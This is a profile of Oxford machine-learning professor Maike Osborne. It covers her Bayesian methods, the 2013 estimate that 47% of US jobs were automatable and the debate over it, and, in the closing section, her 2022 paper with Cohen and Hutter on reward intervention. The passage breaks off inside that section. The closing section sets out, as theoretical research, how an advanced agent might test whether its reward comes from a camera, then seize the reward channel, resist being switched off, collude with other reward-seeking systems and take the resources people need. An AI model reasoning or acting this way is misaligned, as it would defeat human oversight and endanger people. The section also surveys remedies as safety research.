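# Maike (Michael) Osborne on automation forecasts and reward-seeking AI agents

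## Osborne's research and the 2013 estimate that 47% of US jobs could be automated

Maike Osborne is Professor of Machine Learning at the University of Oxford and a co-founder of Mind Foundry. Machine learning is the branch of artificial intelligence (AI) in which computers find patterns in examples. Outside that field, Osborne is known mainly for estimating in 2013, with the economist Carl Benedikt Frey, that 47% of US employment was in occupations that machines could take over. She has since argued, with Michael Cohen and Marcus Hutter, that a sufficiently advanced AI agent trained to earn a numerical reward would take control of the process that delivers it. She has also called on governments to stop an AI race that, in her view, could end in human extinction. Her best-known papers and her 2023 evidence to the UK Parliament are under the name Michael Osborne.

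### Her posts and her company

Osborne holds her chair in Oxford's Department of Engineering Science. She also directs a doctoral training centre in autonomous intelligent machines and systems and co-directs the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, according to *Maike Osborne*, a page by ELLIS Oxford, part of a European research network of which she is a fellow. She launched the initiative with Robert Trager to work out how regulation and politics can address the harms of AI, according to the University of Oxford's *Meeting the needs of society with AI*. She is also a fellow of Exeter College and a faculty member of the Oxford-Man Institute, which studies quantitative finance. More recently, she founded the Bayesian Governance Lab at Oxford to study how much anyone can know about an AI system.

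She and Stephen Roberts, another Oxford professor of machine learning, founded Mind Foundry in 2016. The company used to work in insurance, civil infrastructure and defence, and the insurer Aioi Nissay Dowa was among its partners. It now appears to sell mainly to the military, based on its current home page, *Machine Learning for Defence & National Security*. One product, SENTRY, merges data from many sensors into a single picture of a battlespace. Another, NIGHTINGALE, helps specialists who listen for threats through acoustic sensors decide which sounds to check first. An earlier version of the company's *Leadership Team* page listed both founders as Chief Science Officers. They are listed only as founders on the home page, so it is unclear whether Osborne still holds that post.

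### Machines that report their own uncertainty

Osborne's technical work is Bayesian. Bayesian inference starts with a probability for each possible explanation and revises it as evidence comes in. The new probability is proportional to the old one multiplied by the chance of seeing that evidence if the explanation were true. Suppose one sensor in a hundred is faulty, and a test flags 90% of faulty sensors but also 5% of sound ones. Among 10,000 sensors, the test will flag 90 of the 100 faulty ones and 495 of the 9,900 sound ones, so a flagged sensor has about a 15% chance (90 in 585) of being faulty.

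Many practical problems involve an unknown function, such as how a battery's life depends on its temperature and charging rate. A Gaussian process is a statistical model that learns a function from examples and reports how uncertain each prediction is. It assumes that the function's values at any set of points follow a joint bell-shaped distribution, in which similar inputs tend to have similar outputs. Frey and Osborne (2013), in *The Future of Employment*, give the two formulas that do the work:

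m(x\*) = K(x\*, X) K(X, X)⁻¹ y

V(x\*) = K(x\*, x\*) − K(x\*, X) K(X, X)⁻¹ K(X, x\*)

Here X stands for the inputs already seen, y for their outputs and x\* for a new input, while K measures how closely the outputs at two points should move together. The first line gives the prediction, a weighted sum of the known outputs. The second gives its variance, which starts at its value with no data and shrinks more the closer the known examples are to the new input. Far from every example, the variance barely shrinks, so the prediction remains very uncertain.

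Bayesian optimisation uses a model of this sort to choose the next costly experiment. If a laboratory can afford twenty battery tests, the model predicts the result of every untried setting along with its uncertainty, and the procedure picks a setting whose predicted result is either good or uncertain enough to be worth testing. Probabilistic numerics applies the same reasoning to the computer's own calculations. When a program estimates the area under a curve from a few points, its answer will be somewhat wrong, so a probabilistic method treats the true area as unknown and returns an estimate with a margin of error. Osborne has applied her methods to the search for planets around other stars and to pigeon navigation, as the University of Oxford's *Maike Osborne* records. In another project, the methods let self-driving cars work out when roadworks might have made their maps wrong.

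This approach can make AI more reliable. In *Maike Osborne*, a statement for the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that works on extreme risks from technology, Osborne writes that "a system should know, and say, how much it does not know." At the roadworks, a car that trusts an outdated map is dangerous, whereas a car that detects its own uncertainty can slow down or hand over to the driver. For this to work, the uncertainty has to be calibrated, meaning that about 80% of the predictions to which a model gives an 80% chance come true.

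Her newer work applies that standard to the testing of AI systems. In the same statement, she complains that people base serious decisions on single scores from fixed tests, without accounting for how uncertain the scores are or when they stop being valid. She proposes treating testing as a running series of experiments, in which evaluators choose each measurement based on what they already believe and the resources it requires, and every safety claim has an expiry date because developers keep updating the system. In *Flying blind into the AI age*, Osborne and Barez (2026) also called for better tools to measure the safety of advanced AI. Systems may behave differently when they are aware of a test, and Osborne treats it as an open question whether test results can reveal, even in principle, how such a system will behave in use.

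Another limit, which better measurement would not remove, is that Bayesian inference can estimate what is likely but not what is worth pursuing. Reinforcement learning trains a system to choose actions that increase a numerical signal, called the reward, which designers intend to represent something they want done. A system could predict with perfect calibration which actions will raise its reward and still do things its designers would never have wanted. Osborne's 2022 paper with Cohen and Hutter is about this kind of failure.

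### What Frey and Osborne thought machines could not do

*The Future of Employment* first appeared as a working paper in September 2013. The journal *Technological Forecasting and Social Change* published its version online in 2016, and researchers usually cite the 2017 volume. Frey and Osborne examined how susceptible existing jobs were to "computerisation", by which they meant automation through computer-controlled equipment.

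In 2003 the economists David Autor, Frank Levy and Richard Murnane divided work into routine tasks, which follow explicit rules that a computer can carry out, and non-routine tasks, which nobody understands well enough to program. Their examples of non-routine tasks included driving a car through city traffic and reading the handwriting on a cheque. By 2010 Google had modified several Toyota Priuses to drive themselves. Frey and Osborne concluded that the division no longer determined what computers could do, because a machine with enough data could learn a task by recognising patterns, without anyone writing down the rules.

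They therefore focused on human abilities that they judged hard to automate, which they called engineering bottlenecks. They named three and argued that almost any task could already be automated unless it required one of them.

The first was perception and manipulation. Robots of the time could measure the shape of a room but had trouble picking out objects in a cluttered one, or noticing and recovering when they dropped something. The second was creative intelligence. Programs could already produce many new drawings and pieces of music, but engineers had no way to state human values clearly enough for a program to tell a good novelty from a worthless one. The third, social intelligence, covered negotiation, persuasion and care. Frey and Osborne noted that recognising emotion as it happens was difficult, and that chat programs had so far failed to convince judges in an annual contest that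 they were human.

They did not expect machines to replace people within the next decade or two in work that relied heavily on these abilities, but they thought some tasks could be simplified to reduce the need for them. Kiva Systems, a robotics firm that Amazon bought in 2012, had put bar-code stickers on warehouse floors to help its robots navigate. Builders could similarly make parts of a house in a factory, where conditions hardly vary, which is one reason many construction jobs were rated as automatable.

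### From 70 labels to 702 probabilities

Frey and Osborne took their job descriptions from O\*NET, a database developed for the US Department of Labor that draws on surveys of workers and experts about what each occupation involves. Its 2010 version covered 903 occupations. They merged some to match the government's employment statistics and dropped those without data, which left 702 occupations accounting for 138 million jobs.

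O\*NET had no rating for how easily a machine could do a job, so Frey and Osborne labelled 70 occupations by hand with a group of machine-learning researchers, drawing on a workshop at Oxford's engineering department. They read each occupation's task descriptions and labelled it 1 if they judged that state-of-the-art equipment could do all of its tasks, given enough data, and 0 if not. They labelled only the occupations about which they felt most confident. Thirty-seven got a 1, including cashiers, paralegals and taxi drivers, and 33 got a 0, including surgeons, clergy and fashion designers.

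Next they picked nine O\*NET variables to represent the bottlenecks. Finger dexterity, manual dexterity and work in cramped spaces represented perception and manipulation. Originality and knowledge of the fine arts represented creativity. For social intelligence they used social perceptiveness, negotiation, persuasion and caring for others. Most of the ratings describe the level of ability a job demands. For manual dexterity, screwing in a light bulb is at the low end of the scale and open-heart surgery is at the high end.

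Each occupation was now a list of nine numbers, and 70 of the lists had a label. A Gaussian process learned from these 70 a function f, which amounts to a hidden score for automatability, and a standard formula turned the score into a probability:

P = 1 / (1 + e⁻ᶠ)

A score of zero gives a probability of one half, and a score of 2 gives about 0.88. By default, the model assigns a probability of one half to an occupation quite unlike any of the 70, which is a reasonable way to represent ignorance.

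To test the classifier, Frey and Osborne trained it on a random half of the labelled occupations, had it predict the labels of the other half, and repeated this a hundred times. They measured success by the AUC, which is the chance that the model ranks a randomly chosen automatable occupation above a randomly chosen non-automatable one. Random guessing would score 0.5 and a perfect model would score 1. Their best model scored 0.894, against 0.827 for a simpler one that added up the nine ratings with fixed weights. This good score showed that the researchers' judgements followed a consistent pattern in the O\*NET ratings. It could not show that the judgements were right, as Frey and Osborne acknowledged, because nobody can check whether an occupation is truly automatable until somebody automates it. They treated their own labels as noisy measurements of whether an occupation was automatable,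 and let the model's predictions override them.

The classifier's result for waiters and waitresses contradicted the researchers' label. The researchers had given the occupation a 0, meaning they thought no machine could do the whole job. The classifier compared the nine ratings for waiters with those of the other labelled occupations and gave waiters a probability of 0.94, the same as accountants. Evidently their ratings looked much more like those of jobs labelled 1. Five other labelled occupations also received probabilities on the opposite side of 0.5 from their labels. The researchers thought surveyors were automatable, for example, but the model gave them 0.38. Frey and Osborne regarded such reversals as correcting probable mistakes. A reader who trusts the original label for waiters could as easily take that reversal as a sign that the nine ratings leave out something that matters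 in a restaurant.

### What the 47% means

With a probability for every occupation, Frey and Osborne drew lines at 0.3 and 0.7 and added up the employment in each group.

| Group | Probability | Share of US employment | Examples, with their probabilities |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low risk | Below 0.3 | 33% | Registered nurses (0.009), lawyers (0.035), firefighters (0.17) |
| Medium risk | 0.3 to 0.7 | 19% | Economists (0.43), delivery drivers (0.69) |
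| High risk | Above 0.7 | 47% | Carpenters (0.72), waiters (0.94), telemarketers (0.99) |

The shares come to 99% because of rounding. The high-risk group amounts to roughly 65 million jobs.

The 47% figure is the share of US employment in occupations that scored above 0.7. The estimate gives every worker in an occupation the same risk and counts each occupation either in full or not at all. Carpenters, at 0.72, therefore add as much per worker to the total as telemarketers, at 0.99. Delivery drivers, whom the researchers had labelled automatable, fell 0.01 short of the threshold and are left out, while all waiters are counted. The University of Oxford's profile of Osborne says that 47% of work might be automatable, which is not quite the same claim, since a job in the high-risk group may still include hours of work that no machine can do.

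The high-risk group included most workers in transport and logistics, most office support staff, and much of production, sales and services. Pay and education both fell as the probability of automation rose. Frey and Osborne expected this first wave of automation to be followed by a plateau, while engineers slowly solved problems of perception and manipulation, and then by a second wave that depended on creative and social intelligence. Their averages support the part of this forecast about creative and social intelligence better than the part about perception and manipulation. Low-risk jobs demanded far more originality than high-risk ones (51 against 32 on O\*NET's scale) and more skill at persuasion (48 against 32). But manual dexterity, supposedly a bottleneck to automation, averaged 22 in low-risk jobs, 34 in medium-risk and 36 in high-risk, so it did little to keep an occupation out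 of the 47%.

Frey and Osborne estimated which jobs could technically be automated, and wrote that they "make no attempt to estimate how many jobs will actually be automated." They described the high-risk occupations as "potentially automatable over some unspecified number of years, perhaps a decade or two". Whether employers would automate them depended on wages, the price of machines, regulation and public resistance, none of which the model included. The model also left out the jobs that new technology creates, and covered only the mix of jobs that existed in 2010. A forecast of unemployment would have had to account for all of this. Osborne has since said that she worries more about workers losing income than about mass unemployment, according to the same University of Oxford profile.

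Parts of the paper still read like a forecast. Frey and Osborne suggested that the probabilities could serve as "a rough timeline", with the highest-scoring occupations going first, and wrote that most transport and office workers "are likely to be substituted by computer capital". The method gives little support for this. The researchers who labelled the training data considered what the equipment of 2013 could do with enough data. They did not estimate dates, so a classifier trained on their answers had no information about time. The "decade or two" was Frey and Osborne's own judgement of how fast the technology would spread and improve, and should be weighed as expert opinion. They warned that predicting technological progress is "notoriously difficult".

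## Critics of the estimate, later forecasts and what happened to jobs

Much of the argument over the 47% figure is about whether machines take over whole occupations or only some of the tasks within them. Critics used the same judgements about technology as Frey and Osborne but applied them to what individual workers report doing, rather than to occupations, and got much lower numbers.

### Whole occupations or single tasks

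The best-known recalculation is by Arntz, Gregory and Zierahn (2016), in *The risk of automation for jobs in OECD countries*, a working paper for the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), whose members are mostly rich countries. They used the OECD's Survey of Adult Skills, which asks workers in many countries about the tasks they do. They accepted the 2013 probabilities, matched them by occupation to the American respondents, and fitted a regression of this kind:

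y = β₁x₁ + β₂x₂ + … + βₙxₙ + error

Here y is the probability that Frey and Osborne gave the worker's occupation. Each x is something the survey records about the worker or the job, such as time spent influencing other people, and each β measures how much that characteristic raises or lowers the probability. The fitted equation then gives each worker a probability based on their own answers. Only 9% of American workers had a probability of 70% or above, and the average share across 21 OECD countries was also 9%.

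Their explanation was that people in supposedly high-risk occupations also do things that machines find hard. Frey and Osborne gave bookkeeping clerks a 0.98 probability of automation, but only 24% of them do their job without any group work or face-to-face contact. For retail salespeople, whose probability was 0.92, the share is 4%.

The same technology can yield either figure, depending on whether jobs are scored by occupation or by task. Suppose that 47 of 100 workers are clerks, that clerks as an occupation score 0.72, and that everyone else scores close to zero. An occupation-based estimate puts all the clerks above the 0.7 threshold, so 47% of jobs are at high risk. Now suppose a survey finds that 9 of the clerks only process records, which gives them a score of 0.95, while the other 38 also deal with customers, which gives them 0.67. The clerks' average is still 0.72, but a task-based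 estimate puts only 9% of jobs at high risk because those 38 clerks now fall just below the threshold.

The next OECD study, Nedelkoska and Quintini's *Automation, skills use and training* (2018), covered 32 countries and used survey questions closer to Frey and Osborne's bottlenecks. They fitted their model to Canadian respondents, whose occupations the survey recorded in more detail (Quintini, 2019, *Automation, Skills Use and Training*, conference slides). They estimated that 14% of jobs had a probability of automation above 0.7 and another 32% had one between 0.5 and 0.7. In *Ensuring good jobs for all*, the OECD expects jobs in this second group to change significantly as machines take over some of their tasks.

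Osborne and Frey (2018) answered both studies in *Automation and the future of work*, a note for the Oxford Martin School, the research institute where Frey directs a programme on the future of work. They objected that the 9% study had included sex, education and income in its equation. An accountant would then seem harder to automate than a lower-paid colleague, and a female taxi driver with a doctorate would seem safer than a man who had driven for decades. This is a good objection, because low pay often goes with automatable work but does not make the work automatable. Osborne and Frey thought Nedelkoska and Quintini might have reached a higher figure because they left such variables out.

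They also doubted that people in the same occupation do such different work. They argued that every lorry driver is exposed once lorries can drive themselves. Employers can also simplify tasks to suit a machine. For example, farm labourers in 1900 did different work depending on soil and weather, but nearly all of them in rich countries ended up with tractors. In the OECD's own results, the median job had a 48% probability of automation, which makes the two sets of results look closer than 14% and 47%.

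In *Behind the headline number* (2019), the economists Coelli and Borland supported part of this reply, although they otherwise rejected the 2013 study. They concluded that the 9% figure owed little to differences between workers in the same occupation. The main cause seemed to be that the survey data sorted people into only 39 broad groups. If a group combines an occupation at 0.95 with an equally large one at 0.35, its average is 0.65, and workers who belong above the high-risk line are counted below it. The 9% is therefore poor evidence of how much tasks vary within an occupation. The critics are still right that the 47% ignores this variation, but nobody has measured well how much it matters.

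### Doubts about the expert labels

Coelli and Borland's main complaint was about the 70 hand-labelled occupations used to train the classifier. The experts had labelled accountants and auditors as fully automatable, but the official description of that occupation includes interpreting records to give advice, and its tasks include interviewing staff and designing the systems that would automate reporting. Coelli and Borland suspected that the experts knew too little about what accountants and auditors do. They also suggested that technologists may be inclined to expect large effects from technology.

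The experts also had to assume that plenty of data was available, which was a flaw in the question because collecting information is a large part of many skilled jobs. Of the 13 non-routine office and professional occupations that they labelled automatable, 12 score average or above for "getting information". A classifier trained on these labels can smooth out random mistakes, but it will reproduce the optimism that runs through all of them.

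Osborne and Frey's note came out a year before this criticism, but it contains a partial answer. Their model was better than the OECD's at predicting labels it had not been trained on. They considered this the only reasonable way to compare the two, since both studies took their only information about automatability from those labels. That is a fair argument against the OECD's model, but it doesn't address doubts about the labels themselves.

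Osborne and Frey had one piece of outside evidence for the classifier, which had rated waiters' work as automatable when the experts had not. They wrote that it "was proven right" when Eatsa, a restaurant chain without waiters, opened in 2016. This claims too much, because a restaurant designed to need no waiters does not show that a machine can do what waiters do elsewhere. The University of Oxford's later account, *Informing policy by raising awareness of the societal and economic effects*, is more careful, describing the classifier as "somewhat borne out" by tablets that take orders in American restaurants.

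The headline figure also depends on the probability cutoff for "high risk". When Coelli and Borland lowered it from 0.7 to 0.5, the share of jobs at high risk was 64%; at 0.9 it was 31%. They also doubted the forecast that automation would come in two waves with a plateau between them. Frey and Osborne had inferred the plateau from the small number of occupations with middling probabilities. Coelli and Borland thought this gap probably arose from applying the formula that turns scores into probabilities to labels split almost evenly between yes and no. Osborne and Frey took the gap as a sign that their model made confident predictions, and the model's success in predicting labels not used to train it gives their view some support.

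In the 2018 note, Frey and Osborne wrote that their study "wasn't even a prediction", but two years later Frey told the New Statesman that it was "the most methodologically solid prediction out there".

### A forecast in which occupations could grow

In 2017 Osborne co-wrote an actual forecast, *The Future of Skills: Employment in 2030*, with Hasan Bakhshi, Jonathan Downing and Philippe Schneider for Nesta, a British innovation foundation, and the education company Pearson. Experts at workshops in the United States and Britain judged whether particular occupations would grow, shrink or hold steady by 2030, considering ageing populations, globalisation and other trends as well as technology. A machine-learning model then extended their judgements to the remaining occupations.

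About one worker in ten was in an occupation likely to grow, and about one in five was in one likely to shrink. The model could not predict the prospects of the other roughly seven in ten with much confidence. The one-in-five figure does not correct the 47%, because the two studies measured different things. An occupation that machines could do may still grow if demand rises or nobody buys the machines, and a shrinking occupation may still employ millions of people.

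### The bottlenecks after ChatGPT

The release of ChatGPT in November 2022 made the 2013 bottlenecks look less secure. Large language models (LLMs), which learn from huge amounts of text to predict the next word, could now write essays, jokes and computer code. In their 2023 reappraisal, *Generative AI and the Future of Work*, Frey and Osborne asked whether they had underestimated how much machines would soon be able to do.

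AI had advanced most in social intelligence. By 2023, software could pick out the phrases most likely to persuade a customer, and Walmart was using AI to negotiate prices with some suppliers. Frey and Osborne now expected telemarketers, travel agents and call-centre operators to disappear. Their rule of thumb was that the more transactional a relationship is, the easier it is to automate. Amazon, for instance, kept human account managers for its largest brands and left smaller contracts to AI.

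Frey and Osborne thought meeting in person would remain valuable. They wrote that if a machine writes everyone's love letters, the first date matters more. Some doctors are much better than others at getting patients to take life-saving medicines, and they thought trust built face to face probably helps. When venture capitalists had to work remotely during the pandemic, they relied on partners they already knew.

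Frey and Osborne conceded less about creativity. They argued that an LLM could imitate Shakespeare because his plays were in its training data, but someone who wants a new kind of art cannot say in advance what the program should aim for. Their example was Marcel Duchamp's *Fountain*, a urinal exhibited as art, which no mixture of impressionist paintings would have produced. Manual work outside controlled settings also remained hard to automate. Driverless vehicles mostly operated in harbours, mines and warehouses, and machines had usually replaced manual workers only after people redesigned the work. Lamplighters, for example, lost their jobs without anyone building a robot to climb lamp posts. Frey and Osborne used this example as another reply to the task-based studies, which would have rated lamplighters as safe.

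Frey and Osborne (2023), in *Jobs will be automated, but not because of the latest Generative AI*, concluded that generative AI was "not yet an automation technology", because a person still had to prompt it and then select, check and edit the results. They expected the largest gains to go to less skilled workers, who could now produce work of average quality. That makes skilled occupations easier to enter, and the newcomers may push down pay. Creative professionals, for example, may keep their work but earn less from it, according to the Oxford Internet Institute's *Generative AI has potential to disrupt labour markets*. In Computer Weekly's *AI interview*, Osborne had drawn a similar lesson from the Luddites, who smashed textile machinery in the 1810s. She said that they faced real threats to their livelihoods, and that industrialisation brought English workers no wage gains "for something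 like 60 years".

The weakest part of the reappraisal was its forecast of AI progress. Frey and Osborne suggested that LLMs might already be close to their upper limit, since developers had used much of the internet's text, training was expensive and chips were improving more slowly. Models have improved greatly since then, and a person no longer has to steer every step. The Remote Labor Index, which Mazeika and colleagues introduced in October 2025, tests AI agents, systems that carry out long tasks by themselves, on real freelance projects in fields such as architecture and video animation. It measures how often evaluators judge the result at least as good as a human professional's. The best agent scored 2.5% at the launch. In November 2026, the AI company Anthropic reported 41.3% for its model Claude Fable 5.2 in *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2*.

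An agent completing a project doesn't mean that a person has lost a job. The projects in the index come with a written brief and all the necessary files, whereas a working freelancer also has to find clients, work out what they want and answer for mistakes. If an agent succeeds on 41% of projects, somebody has to identify the 59% that failed. Freelancers can also use the agents themselves to take on more projects, and cheaper animation may lead more people to order it. The index measures technical ability, as the 2013 study tried to do, and doesn't measure the effect on employment.

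### Employment in the high-risk occupations

Coelli and Borland compared the 2013 probabilities with employment figures from the US Bureau of Labor Statistics for 2013 to 2018. Employment grew by about 7.4% in the high-risk occupations and 10.9% in other occupations, a gap that could easily be due to chance. When they used the full range of probabilities, employment in an occupation with a probability of 1 grew about 6.6 percentage points less than in one with a probability of 0, a difference unlikely to be due to chance.

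Most of this relationship disappeared, however, once they allowed for the older division between routine and non-routine work, and the 2013 probabilities then added nothing reliable. Routine office and sales jobs grew by about 1%, while the other broad groups grew by 11% or 12%. Frey and Osborne had called the older framework inadequate for explaining the new technology, but it predicted job growth better over these five years. Frey and Osborne could fairly reply that five years is a short time.

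In other countries, employment in high-risk occupations grew more slowly but did not collapse. Georgieff and Milanez (2021), in the OECD study *What happened to jobs at high risk of automation?*, found that between 2012 and 2019 employment grew by 6% in high-risk occupations and 18% in low-risk ones. Handel (2022), in *Growth trends for selected occupations considered at risk from automation*, written for the US Bureau of Labor Statistics, found little sign that job losses were speeding up in occupations that commentators had called threatened. The OECD's *Policy Brief on the Future of Work* (2018) reported higher unemployment among workers in high-risk occupations, and hourly pay 4.3% lower for every 10% of extra risk. But these occupations tend to need little education, which would lower pay and raise unemployment even without automation.

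Research on generative AI is more worrying for young workers. In *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2025) examined American payroll records up to mid-2025. They found that employment among workers aged 22 to 25 in the occupations most exposed to AI had fallen by 13% relative to less exposed occupations since late 2022. Employment among older workers in the same occupations had held steady or grown. In *Large Language Models, Small Labor Market Effects*, Humlum and Vestergaard (2025) found no measurable effect of chatbots on pay or working hours in 11 exposed occupations in Denmark. Both could be right, since an employer can stop hiring beginners without changing the pay of its existing staff. Neither study covers the much more capable agents of 2026.

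Software developers are among the exposed occupations in the American study, and the youngest developers had some of the largest job losses. The 2013 study had rated software engineers as low risk. If the pattern lasts, it will be evidence against the 2013 ranking of occupations, and the ranking matters more than whether the total was 47%.

### Fashion models and persuasion

In January 2023 Osborne defended one of the 2013 predictions before the House of Commons Science and Technology Committee. She said that she and Frey "were laughed at" for giving fashion models a 98% probability of being automatable, but that firms were now selling images of digital models to fashion brands (*Oral evidence*, 2023). She concluded that AI was directly automating fashion models.

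Her example shows that software can replace a model in some photographs, but the 98% referred to the whole job, which also includes catwalk shows and trying on clothes for designers. One occupation also cannot show whether the 2013 probabilities were well calibrated. The people who laughed at the prediction were probably wrong, but it has been only partly confirmed.

She also told the committee that AI was unlikely to compete with humans for some time at tasks requiring a deep understanding of people, such as "leadership, mentoring, negotiation or persuasion". She was confident this would hold for at least five years, until January 2028. The forecast failed early on persuasion. GPT-4 appeared within two months, and Salvi and colleagues (2025), in *On the conversational persuasiveness of GPT-4*, had it debate people online. When it had personal details about its opponent, it was more persuasive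 in 64% of the debates with a clear winner. Osborne soon took a different view of persuasion. In the Computer Weekly interview, she described how an AI might use persuasive text to get a laboratory worker to release a virus.

Later that year, Frey and Osborne described Walmart's use of AI in negotiations. This counts against another part of the forecast, although the negotiations were routine talks over price. The forecast has held up better for leadership and mentoring, which depend more on the personal contact that the reappraisal emphasised.

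### What governments did with the number

The University of Oxford's account of the study's influence lists governments and international bodies that used its probabilities. In 2015 Andrew Haldane, then chief economist of the Bank of England, estimated that up to 15 million British and 80 million American jobs were at risk of automation. The American figure exceeds Frey and Osborne's estimate of roughly 65 million because Haldane multiplied each occupation's probability by its number of workers, so every occupation added to the total. He kept the study's main qualification by describing the result as a rough estimate of jobs that were potentially automatable.

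In 2016, President Obama's Council of Economic Advisers matched the probabilities to wages and used the results to argue for training to help "displaced workers" into new jobs. That wording treats the technical potential for automation as if it were coming unemployment. A White House report at the end of that year, *Artificial Intelligence, Automation, and the Economy*, was more careful about the numbers and gave a range from 9% to 47%. The World Bank kept more of the authors' caution, estimating that two-thirds of jobs in developing countries were susceptible to automation but adding that low wages and slow adoption of technology would soften the effects.

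The study's qualifications got the least attention from the general public. In 2015 the BBC, with help from Frey and Osborne, built an online tool that let people look up the probability for their own occupation. It drew 1.3 million views on its first day. The BBC called it "Will a robot take your job?", a question that Frey and Osborne had expressly declined to answer in their 2013 study.

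## Why an advanced agent might take control of its own reward

Cohen, Hutter and Osborne (2022) argued in *Advanced Artificial Agents Intervene in the Provision of Reward* that if people trained an agent far more capable than themselves to earn reward, it could conclude that "what satisfied us was the sending of the reward itself". It would then have a motive for reward intervention, which means taking control of the process that delivers its reward and no longer doing what the reward was meant to encourage. The argument is theoretical and concerns agents that do not yet exist. Michael Cohen, the lead author, was Osborne's doctoral student, and Marcus Hutter is known for mathematical theories of idealised agents.

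### The box and the camera

Cohen and Hutter explained the idea for general readers in *The danger of advanced artificial intelligence controlling its own feedback*, published in The Conversation. They imagine a magic box that displays how good the world is as a number from 0 to 1. A camera reads the number, and the agent receives it as reward. This setup is favorable to the designers because the box measures exactly what they care about, and only the delivery of the number can go wrong.

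To plan well, the agent has to work out what its reward depends on. According to the distal model, reward equals the number on the box. According to the proximal model, it equals whatever number the camera sees. While nothing comes between the box and the camera, the two numbers are identical and every past reward fits both models equally well. In Bayesian terms, the evidence cancels out:

P(proximal | data) / P(distal | data) = P(proximal) / P(distal)

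The agent's relative confidence in the two models stays where it started, however much ordinary data it collects.

Designers might try to rule out the proximal model by holding wrong numbers in front of the camera during training and pressing a button to signal that they do not count. In *Michael Cohen on Input Tampering in Advanced RL Agents*, an episode of the podcast Hear This Idea, Cohen replied that a slightly longer proximal model would still fit the training data, one in which reward is what the camera sees unless someone presses the button. He thought enough such complications might lead an agent to dismiss the proximal model, and he wanted people to study the idea.

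The ambiguity also arises without a magic box. The University of Oxford's *Future AI could present a serious danger to humans* gives the example of an agent that designers reward when its camera detects a smile. The agent could glue a photograph of a smiling person to the camera.

### Six assumptions

Cohen restated the paper's assumptions in an essay of his own, *AI X-risk >35% mostly based on a recent peer-reviewed argument* (2022). In plain words, they are:

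1. **Good hypotheses.** A sufficiently advanced agent thinks up explanations of its surroundings at least as well as a person does. People can think of the proximal model, so the agent will too.
2. **Rational learning.** The agent weighs the costs and benefits of finding things out. It will therefore test the two models if the answer is worth more than the test costs.
3. **No strong bias.** The agent has no overwhelming built-in preference for the distal model, so it does not dismiss the proximal one without a test.
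4. **Cheap tests.** The agent can compare the models at little cost, for example by putting a card between the box and the camera. If its reward matches the card, the distal model is wrong, and from then on the agent tries to control what the camera sees.
5. **Available means.** If nobody can show that a feat is impossible, an agent with enough ways of acting can probably achieve it. Some plan for gaining lasting control of the reward therefore probably exists.
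6. **Superior play.** A sufficiently advanced agent beats a weaker one in any contest that it is possible to win. People who try to stop it will therefore fail.

An example with invented numbers shows why a small doubt can justify the test. Suppose the box shows 0.6 and the agent gives the proximal model a 1% chance of being true. The agent could spend one step holding a card marked 1 in front of the camera. If the proximal model is true, it can leave the card there and gain an extra 0.4 at every later step. Over 1,000 steps that adds up to 400, so the expected gain is 1% of 400, or 4. The agent loses at most about 0.6, the reward for the step it spends on the test. With only 10 steps left, the expected gain falls to 0.04, and a test that loses 0.6 is not worth running. The expected gain equals the loss at 150 steps.

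Once the agent has adopted the proximal model, putting a card in front of the camera would not be enough, because people would remove it and switch the agent off. The agent would need to prevent that and protect the camera from anything else that might damage it, including asteroids. Cohen says in the podcast that an agent maximising long-run reward would still act to raise its chance of success from 99.9999% to 99.99999%. More energy can always provide a little more security, so the agent would compete with people for the energy they need to grow food. People would starve if the agent were better than them at acquiring resources.

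This last step requires an agent that cares about reward very far into the future and has no reason to stop at "safe enough". People usually stop there because extra effort means giving up something they value, but an agent that values only reward would lose nothing it cares about by using all the energy on Earth. Cohen said it was unclear how anyone would build a dislike of using energy into such an agent.

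Cohen also doubted that other AI systems could restrain the agent. If those systems were also trained on reward, the most advanced agent could offer to secure maximum reward for all of them, and they would have no reason to refuse. This argument holds only if the other systems want reward, which is one of the main points in dispute.

### Remedies and what worried Cohen about them

The paper covers five approaches that might avoid the problem, and Cohen explained his worries about them in the podcast. One is myopia, making the agent care only about its next few rewards. As in the example with 10 steps, the agent would then give up more reward by testing than it could expect to gain. Myopia fails if the test requires giving up very little, however, because an expected gain of 0.04 would justify losing 0.01. Cohen worried that an agent meant to care only about the next hour might break the clock.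 Designers would then have to consider how long it takes to break a clock, which is much less time than it takes to seize power. He had also proposed sealing a myopic agent in a room with the operator who rewards it, and having it care only about rewards given before the door opens. This is meant to keep it from planning to gain power outside, but people outside would benefit only from what the operator learned.

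Cohen's favourite remedy was imitation learning, in which a system predicts what a person would do and then does it. No person has taken over the world, so a good imitator should not do so either. But many developers will want systems that outperform people.

Quantilization is meant to get some of that extra performance safely. A quantilizer acts as a person would on an unusually good day, for instance by choosing from the best 10% of the actions that its model of human behaviour rates as likely. But when the model is uncertain in a new situation, it may assign a one-in-a-million chance to an action that no person would take, because its training data don't rule that action out. If designers ask for performance so good that a person would reach it once in a trillion tries, the quantilizer can choose that action.

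A risk-averse agent considers many models of the world and judges each plan by the worst outcome that any plausible model predicts. Some model will predict disaster from any radically new plan, so the agent avoids such plans and asks a human mentor to act when every option looks bad. Such an agent is hard to build. Cohen was trying to build one with Gaussian processes, which are central to Osborne's work, but had not got them to run efficiently enough.

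In inverse reinforcement learning, the agent receives no reward signal. It watches people act, infers what they want and pursues that. The ambiguity between the two models also arises here, because people's actions reliably cause a record of them to reach the agent's machine. The agent could conclude that people act in order to produce these records, and take over the machine to ensure that it keeps receiving them. Cohen thought an agent might dismiss this explanation more readily than the proximal model of reward.

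Hutter had already worked with Everitt and other colleagues on *Reward tampering problems and solutions in reinforcement learning*, which analysed when an agent has a reason to interfere with its reward process. The agent might, for example, rewrite the program that calculates its reward. To prevent this, Everitt, Kumar and Hutter proposed in *Designing agent incentives to avoid reward tampering* that the agent should judge every plan by its current program. A plan to replace that program with one that always returns the maximum would then score badly, because the current program would assign little reward to the result. The agent could still feed the program false information, as in the example of the card in front of the camera. In his essay, Cohen objected that their remedy for false information works only if designers can give the agent a complete model of its environment, which is possible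 in chess but not in the real world.

### Staying close to what a person would do

Companies that train chatbots already use something like quantilization. They start with a language model that imitates human text, train it further on reward, and penalise it for moving too far from the original. The penalty is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, where π is the new system's probability of an action and β is the imitator's:

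KL(π‖β) = Σ π log₂(π/β)

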